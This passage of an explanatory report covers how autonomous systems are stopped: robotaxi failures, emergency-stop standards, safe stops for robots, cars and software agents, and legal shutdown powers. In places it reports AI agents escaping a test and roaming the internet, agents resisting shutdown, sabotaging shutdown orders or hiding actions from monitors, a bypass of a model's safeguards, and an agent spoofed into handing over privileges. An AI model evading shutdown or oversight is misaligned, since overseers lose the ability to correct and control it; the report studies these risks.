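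Waymo (2026) later reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that the first signals failed around noon and that its vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some vehicles stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo vehicles operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dark signals did not cause all of these stops, and over 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

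The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) record 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including during one call that lasted 53 minutes.

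The staffing example assumes that vehicles ask for help independently. In the power cut, hundreds of them met the same problem within a few hours, and a shared pool of agents offers little protection against that. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean freeing particular vehicles first. A company that sets its staffing by an average day has not checked whether it has enough agents for an event like this.

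Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days. After they helped to block the streets, the company added alerts for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that vehicles there ask for confirmation less often. Giving the vehicles more autonomy may well be right for dark traffic lights, which they mostly handled without trouble, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions.

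### Training and testing the overseers

Defenders of human oversight reply that these are failures of badly designed oversight. For Gaube and colleagues, an organisation has to make oversight effective through training, suitable displays, enough time and clear responsibilities. They would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which a company can test.

The company can test this by planting known mistakes in an overseer's ordinary work and counting how many she catches. Airport security does this by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was the same kind of test. The oversight it tested mostly failed and got worse over a session, which makes the number of prompts a likely cause.

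Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions might therefore help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently do think about plans. But they may reject a plan simply because they wanted something else, and Anthropic does not report planting dangerous plans to see whether users would catch them.

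There is less evidence that training works. Waymo told Markey that it certifies its agents for each type of request and retrains them every six months, and that an outside firm audited the programme in 2025. In January 2026, one of its vehicles in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent an agent a question about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). There was no crash. The vehicle had waited for the agent's answer, so lack of time was not the problem. It is hard to judge the training from one error unless Waymo also publishes how many such questions its agents answer correctly.

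Yu and colleagues suggest rotating code reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals, but they did not test either idea.

There is clearer evidence that planted errors help improve machines. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also performs equally well however long a session lasts, which is a strong reason to let it check routine actions.

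Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. A developer who sees three such requests a week may well read them properly, and her employer can check by adding a test request.

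## Designing a stop that leaves the system safe

Pressing stop in time helps only if the machine then stops safely. In a safe stop, the control system detects a fault or a command, removes or controls the machine's energy, brings the machine to its safe state, holds it there, and lets it move again only after a person deliberately restarts it.

Faults are harder to detect than commands, because a broken sensor may keep reporting an empty aisle. One remedy is to treat a missing signal as a fault. The Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) requires remote-controlled machinery to stop at once if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a set time.

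Software that learns can also behave wrongly when nothing has malfunctioned. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends putting a simpler "governor" between the learning software and the rest of the system. On the pallet robot, a governor could enforce the speed cap by checking every speed the software proposes. The governor would be much easier to verify because it would not need to model why the software proposed a higher speed.

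Cutting a robot's power doesn't remove all its stored energy. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns in its technical manual that capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can still hold hazardous energy, and that an arm can drop on a worker when a hydraulic line loses pressure. A pallet robot that raises a 500 kg load by one metre stores about 4,900 joules in it, so its safe state includes lowering the load.

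### Stop categories and the emergency stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, summarises them:

| Category | What the machine does | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its drives immediately | Yes |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Yes |
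| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | No |

The last column follows wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry that reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode, probably because a machine with live drives can move again because of a software error. Category 0 relies on the fewest working parts but leaves the motion uncontrolled. Category 1 is usually gentler, but the controller has to keep working until the machine is still.

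ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, sets the rules for the red emergency stop button. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override every other function without impairing protective ones, such as the release of trapped people. The stop must not add new hazards or replace guards and other safeguards, so a builder can't use the button as a reason to leave out a robot's person detector.

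The stop must then hold until somebody manually resets it, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Until then, no start command may take effect. This matters more for autonomous machines, because most of their start commands come from software. If a scheduling program sends a new job to a robot that is idle because of the stop, the robot must not move.

The most demanding rule is that a person deciding whether to press the stop button should not have to consider what will happen next. A bystander has no time to work that out and usually lacks the knowledge to do so. Some autonomous machines cannot easily meet this rule.

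### How far away a person must be

A person may keep walking towards a machine while it stops. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 13855, therefore sets a separation distance. This is the minimum distance between a protective device, such as a light curtain, and the danger zone, so that nobody can reach the danger before it ends. The 2010 edition used the formula S = K × T + C. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the version that replaced it in November 2024:

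S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

K is a person's approach speed, 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. T is the time from detection until the danger has ended, including the safety controls' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. D<sub>DS</sub> is how far a body part can get past the device before the device reacts, which C covered in the old formula. Z allows for problems such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

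Suppose a fixed robot arm stops 0.5 seconds after a light barrier detects someone walking in, and the person covers 800 mm in that time. With another 850 mm for reach and 100 mm for Z, the barrier must stand 1,750 mm from the danger zone. If the arm later takes 0.7 seconds to stop, the barrier is 320 mm too close.

A mobile robot also moves towards the person, so the formula for moving hazards adds the distance it covers before it stops. Suppose the pallet robot's safety controls react in 0.2 seconds and it then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Leaving out the allowances for reach and error, the distances are:

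| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Person walks | Robot travels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.7 s | 1.12 m | 0.45 m | 1.57 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.2 s | 1.92 m | 1.40 m | 3.32 m |

If shelves hide a person until she is two metres from the robot, the robot can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Software that learns new speeds can therefore invalidate a safety distance that an engineer calculated correctly earlier, even if the brakes and sensors haven't changed.

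The builder could cap the robot's speed at the value used in the calculation, or the safety controls could keep recalculating the distance and slow the robot to match, which ISO calls speed and separation control. The second method lets the robot learn more freely, but it only works if the robot's sensors reach far enough. Both methods assume that people walk, and the standard does not cover anyone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine.

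### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Perez compares several technologies to show how stopping gets harder. The escalator is the simplest case, because anyone can see the danger and stopping normally makes riders safer, but an abrupt stop can throw people over. For routine halts, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop", which slowed the escalator over up to 60 inches (1.5 metres). At first it did not publicise the emergency buttons, for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

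After the man trapped in February 2026 died, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about the escalator stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. One case can't show that the campaign worked, but it suggests that making a stop button visible is part of designing it.

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. An automatic system of sensors, logic and valves takes over if a reading crosses a threshold, and engineers commonly design it so that losing power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. Relief valves and physical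 containment provide further protection if the automatic system fails.

Designing a safe stop doesn't help if nobody recognises the problem. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, but the operators blamed a familiar fault involving liquid they thought was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

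Attackers can also target the shutdown system. In 2017, investigators at a petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A robot that updates its own software could alter its shutdown system without any attacker, so its updates should have no access to the code or circuits that stop it.

A stopped train is a danger to the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Today, a crew can clip a wire across the rails so that the signalling system registers that section as occupied and sets its signals to danger.

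Passengers can't always stop current trains directly. If somebody pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This is sensible, but passengers may not know that the alarm has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage, but they saw little response and could not open the doors. About thirteen climbed out onto the track. If pressing a button does not stop a system immediately, the system should at least signal to the person who pressed it that help is coming.

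Fleets of robots have the same network problem. The Waymo cars that waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco helped to block the streets. ISO normally expects an emergency stop button to cover the whole machine, but allows separate zones if stopping all linked machinery would create further hazards. In a warehouse with forty robots, if a worker is trapped under one, the nearby robots need to stop too, but a robot in a fire exit should probably move out of the way before stopping.

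### Keeping a stopped system safe

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. Perez recounts that the engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own. The train also relied on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure.

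Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure then slowly leaked away. Just before 1 am the train began to roll, and at about 1:15 it derailed in the centre of the town. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The train had stopped hours before the accident, so a better emergency brake would not have prevented it. The parked train was safe only while an engine kept running, and somebody could reasonably turn that engine off. Canada's transport regulator responded with rules on securing parked trains, including a ban on leaving locomotives unattended on main track when coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

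A builder can test for this weakness by stopping the machine on the steepest slope it will use, removing every source of power, and waiting to see if it moves. The Machinery Regulation requires a parking device where one is needed for safety. That device can also serve as an ordinary or emergency brake only if it is purely mechanical. For the pallet robot, this favours brakes that are held closed by springs and released by electricity, so that they still hold when the battery is flat.

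### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, explains that a walking humanoid loses the ability to catch itself if it makes a category 0 stop, and that its fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

The energy involved is easy to estimate. If a robot weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the most energy a fall can release is:

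E = m × g × h = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

A 310 kg pallet robot travelling at 2 metres a second has about the same energy as the fall. The fall actually releases somewhat less, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still a little above the floor. But the top of the robot lands fast. The tip of a rigid, uniform pole 1.8 metres tall hits the floor at about 7 metres a second when the pole topples.

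A category 1 stop lets a balancing robot kneel or sit before it loses power. The battery, motors and balancing software must all keep working until the robot is down, but a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. A designer therefore needs a controlled descent for most faults and, for the rest, enough empty floor for the robot to fall without hitting anyone. ISO 13855 doesn't help much in deciding how much floor to keep clear, because it excludes the risks of gravity falls.

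The emergency button is also a problem, because pressing it could make a humanoid fall. If the robot has trapped a worker's arm, a colleague standing next to the button would have to consider whether the robot will fall on him. ISO 13850 is meant to let her press the button without having to consider the consequences.

The Machine Design article argues for graded responses, in which the robot slows down, takes another route or pauses before it needs a hard stop. Fewer hard stops should mean fewer falls. But the article's safety layer would have to assess the robot's surroundings and goals, making it more complicated and harder to verify than a simple governor. FORT also has a commercial interest in new safety systems. It seems reasonable to use graded responses to avoid emergencies, but not to let the final stop depend on them.

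The standards for these machines are not finished. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a trade show that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning none that could safely share a space with people (Tech Briefs, 2025). She also said the industry lacked even a basic emergency stop.

In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics* page listed the planned standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. The draft covers industrial sites that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not settle how a humanoid should stop in a home.

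### Cars that have to find a place to stop

A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger. Engineers therefore use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped condition that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The risk is called minimal because even the best available place to stop may be dangerous. A hard shoulder is usually better than a traffic lane, but stopping in the lane may be better than driving on without working sensors.

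After a fault, the car may have to keep sensing, steering and braking for another half a minute to reach the hard shoulder, so it must be fail-operational for that long. An aircraft must keep operating for much longer. Perez notes that when the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

The usual method is redundancy, such as two brake controllers with separate power supplies. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures affect both controllers at once, for example because of water in a shared housing or a bug in shared software, the chance of losing both rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in a million an hour. Making the two controllers different may therefore help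 more than adding a third identical one.

Redundancy doesn't protect against a car whose parts all work but whose software misclassifies what has happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. In its recall notice that November, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. The taxi therefore tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later in October.

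Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. The mistake was to apply the rule without reliably locating the pedestrian. Cruise's recall changed the software so its cars would stay put after certain collisions.

That change also means some cars will block a lane when they could have moved safely. This is probably the right choice on a city street, since other drivers can usually avoid a stationary car, but a person underneath a moving one can do nothing. It is less clear that it is right on a fast road. On either road, a car that has to move before it stops needs a separate check that the way is clear, including under the car, and a rule for what to do when the check is inconclusive.

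### Stopping a software agent

Stopping a software agent partway through a task can leave the system in an unsafe state. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If someone halts it after 6,000, neither database is complete.

The remedy is a staged commit, in which the agent prepares a change separately and a final step makes all of it live at once. Here, the agent would build the whole new database while the old one stayed in use. A person or an automatic test would check the new database before the switch. If someone halted the agent before the switch, they would lose only the new database.

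Builders can also have an agent take reversible actions where they exist. The agent can move files to a recoverable folder rather than delete them, write a draft rather than send an email, and save a snapshot before it changes a system. Going back to the snapshot, called rollback, can also do damage, because restoring Monday's database erases what other people entered on Tuesday.

Some actions cannot be fully undone. Nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read, and Perez points out that unwinding a completed share trade is slow, costly and incomplete. For these actions, the system can hold the agent's request in a queue for ten minutes before carrying it out. The delay gives people time to intervene but slows the agent, so it is worth adding mainly where a mistake would be serious.

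The most direct way to stop an agent is to take away its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts and services. A language model only produces text and, as Perez explains, separate software turns that text into actions, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model writes. This assumes that the agent cannot obtain other credentials. Agents that resist being stopped are a harder problem. Keys should also expire quickly, because if a key lasts an hour and services never check whether it has been revoked, the agent may keep its access for most of an hour after the stop.

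Revoking all of an agent's credentials at once resembles a category 0 stop and has the same weakness. If the agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another, it can no longer finish or reverse the transfer. A controlled stop would block new tasks, complete or undo the current one, and then revoke the credentials. A separate program should have its own credentials for cleaning up, in case the agent itself is the problem.

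A stop should also account for tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, because they may run after it halts. A July 2026 test of six widely used agent frameworks found that pausing an agent did not reliably halt its pending actions. Perez also cites a 2025 survey reporting that many deployed agents lack rollback and similar safeguards. A buyer should therefore halt an agent midway through a realistic task on a test system and see what still happens over the next day.

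The pallet robot needs rollback as well. After the accident in May, pressing stop would leave the new speeds in its memory, and after a restart it would take the corner just as fast. Someone has to restore the slower speeds before resetting the button.

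## Deciding who may order a shutdown and when service may resume

The stop button on the pallet robot halts only that machine. If the maker has sold the same robot, with the same learning software, to sixty other companies, those robots may also be learning to take corners too fast. Somebody has to decide whether to halt them all and what the maker must show before they run again.

Politicians and journalists call a means of shutting down an AI system in an emergency a "kill switch". Perez argues that such a switch is of little use without rules, and that the rules must settle what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. For the robot, the answers depend on how many machines are involved:

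| Question | One robot | Every robot of that model |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The machine, with its button | The software, through the maker's servers |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone nearby | The maker, or perhaps a regulator |
| What evidence is enough? | A worker in its path | Injury reports and speed logs from several sites |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Mostly the engineers', though workers may see the danger first |

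A stop can fail on any of these points. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. The child can see the danger but has no permission to stop the oven, and the oven has no button that works without an account.

At US refineries, federal law reserves emergency shutdown for qualified operators, while other workers who spot a danger have only the right to refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one. Because halting a pallet robot is usually safe, a warehouse can let anyone stop it and reserve the restart for a named person.

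### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Perez uses aviation as the model for resuming service after a shutdown. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause.

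The cause turned out to be a design flaw in how the flight-control software worked with a sensor and with the pilots. Certification had missed this flaw. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed "before further flight". Returning to service required new software, new training and recertification. The order had set no return date, and the return did not depend on completing the accident investigation.

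The FAA therefore needed much less evidence to stop the planes than to let them fly again. This makes sense for airliners, because grounding them by mistake mostly costs money, while letting an unsafe plane fly can kill everyone on board. The same approach is less obviously right for an AI service that hospitals rely on, because shutting it down by mistake can also hurt people.

### What has stopped AI systems so far

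Perez studied how people stop harmful AI in practice, using about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident under rules fixed in advance. Removing the incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from:

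| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

The 80% figure can't be read as the failure rate of stops, because the study doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is over. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the study counts the incident as "no stop". The database also mostly misses stops that work before anyone gets hurt. That probably affects built-in cut-offs more than court orders, so cut-offs may be much more common than the table suggests.

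The study also grouped the 972 incidents in which nothing stopped the system by what was missing. In 340, somebody could have used an available stop but didn't. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or require its use. In the remaining 126, the technology hadn't been built.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, and authority in only five. Physical harm shows the same pattern, with technology missing in 51 of 64 incidents. A robot maker should therefore probably worry more about whether its stop works than about who may order it. But 35 incidents is a small sample, and Perez did not plan this comparison in advance.

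Some of the coding is also unreliable. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some of that agreement is chance, because two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match anyway. Perez settled the disagreements under rules set beforehand, and personally decided those involving agentic systems or physical harm. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

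The figure of 506 needs the most caution because the coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, although reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible. A reader who gives more weight to this technical limit would classify many incidents as technical instead. The study also used the word "possible" generously, since it classed no incident as impossible to stop.

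### Who has the legal power today

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on "intelligent informatization" and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

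Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the deployer's overseer controls the stop button. No public authority may order anyone to press it, though national authorities can order a high-risk system off the market. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use may present a risk. But the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer often has no independent way to detect the risk.

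In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Anyone who receives such an order must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires companies to respond to serious incidents and also lets state agencies require a suspension or recall.

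None of the forty documents says who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

### Where to cut off an AI service

A warehouse robot has an obvious place to put a button. An agent that runs on rented servers and uses other companies' services doesn't. Perez identifies six places to stop it, usually under the control of different organisations:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there leaves unsolved |
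|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Earlier instructions may still run |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program may try another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
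| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover who buys chips, not what they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The cut may corrupt logs, and outside effects remain |

Stopping an agent at any of these places doesn't undo a payment it has already made.

At each level, a stop can be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a whole data centre. Broader stops tend to disrupt more people unconnected with the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block the criminal's network address or restrict their access. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, several organisations may have to coordinate a broader stop.

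Anyone ordering a stop must therefore know where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Feldgoise and colleagues add that somebody must also verify that the measure worked.

Companies already sell stops for some of these levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the agent's credentials. A more radical proposal, from the Center for a New American Security in 2024, is a chip that runs only with a valid licence. A regulator could stop such a chip by declining to renew its licence. This would work even if nobody could reach the operator, but whoever controlled the licences could also shut down many legitimate users,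 by mistake or on purpose.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why ordering a shutdown depends on knowing where the AI agents came from. Hugging Face could stop the intrusion into its own servers without knowing this or asking anyone's permission. But it could not stop the agents themselves, and a government with a kill-switch law could not have known which company to order to shut them down.

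### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had in effect stopped two AI models a month earlier. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

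On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The authority for the order was unclear. It was an export-control measure, but Perez notes that the government did not publish it or state its legal basis. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

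The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. The government pointed to a demonstrated bypass of Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The last argument is weak because a shutdown ordered only after harm occurs comes too late to prevent it. The point about other models is stronger, since withdrawing one of several similar models may achieve little. The government's assessment prevailed, although there was no rule for deciding whose should.

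Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and the government validated it. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide release on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The 737 MAX's return also depended on a fix, but the FAA's conditions were public and had a statutory basis that the steps in Anthropic's case lacked. The next company to receive such an order will have little idea what it must prove. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it used a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

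### The AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed US proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

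Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would require companies to keep the ability to block users, reduce computing power, disable single capabilities or shut a model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after a serious incident. Serious incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

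A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. The FAA's grounding order had no end date either, but the FAA specified what every aircraft needed before it could fly again.

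The bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to outside customers. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and the model was unreleased. A court might decide that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents got outside it, but amending the bill's wording would be easier.

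In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it fails, its prospects may improve in the next Congress. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers and Lieu will join the House leadership, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

California may act first. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of a kill switch, and on 18 November he released recommendations from a panel of four experts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and they would have to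 report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

According to the article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the plan would require the developer to act first, and an order would stay in force while the company appealed. Independent bodies would regularly test the shutdown procedures. California has none of these powers yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

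### Whether governments should have the power

Supporters of a shutdown power argue mainly that it would allow a faster response. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. It adds that governments have no infrastructure for halting several companies at once. The article *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, stresses that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. But a shutdown power alone would not have shortened those four days, so the case is a stronger argument for monitoring, fast incident reports and a list of whom to call.

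Critics doubt that governments would use the power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to use it wrongly. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires.

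Thierer is probably right about speed. Government agencies ordered 58 of the stops in the incident study, so they can stop AI systems, but Perez finds that they mostly act after the harm is visible. The worry about a false baseline seems weaker because, according to Perez, none of the leading developers' published safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running, so there is not much of a higher standard for the law to lower.

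The power to order shutdowns could be misused, though the Fable order suggests that this danger already exists. A law with defined triggers and a right of review could make arbitrary shutdowns less likely. But an official who finds the new conditions inconvenient might still use export controls, so Congress would have to limit that use too.

A justified stop can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended all deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a second order that did the same. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A sudden shutdown of a widely used AI model could similarly hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the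 government require plans to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI outage.

Attackers can also target a shutdown channel. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Software outside the agent should therefore check who is giving the order and whether that person is authorized to give it.

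The hardest models to shut down are copies running outside the developer's control. According to Al Bayan, California's report concedes that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. A shutdown law would work best for models that companies keep on servers they control, and hardly at all for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

These objections weigh more against the power to order a shutdown than against requiring a company to be able to shut down its own system and to test this regularly. That requirement creates little risk of political misuse and is useful even if the government never gives an order. The power to give orders needs more safeguards. Perez proposes that each order specify the activity to stop, the reasons, what would allow service to resume, and who may certify that this has been done. Each order would also expire after a short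 period unless the authority shows a fresh need. For the sixty warehouses, a regulator might cap the robots' cornering speed for thirty days, let them keep working below the cap, and name the braking test that the maker must pass to have the cap lifted.

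## Preventing self-protection from overriding human control

A stop button or a regulator's order to halt a whole fleet doesn't help if the robot's software works around it. But robots do need some self-protection. Asimov's third law told robots to protect their own existence unless this conflicted with protecting or obeying people. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) were puzzled that many expensive commercial robots could not fully protect themselves. The cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner detected stairs, while bomb-disposal robots relied on a remote operator who might be tired, overloaded and working with a time delay. Murphy and Woods compared this reliance to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck.

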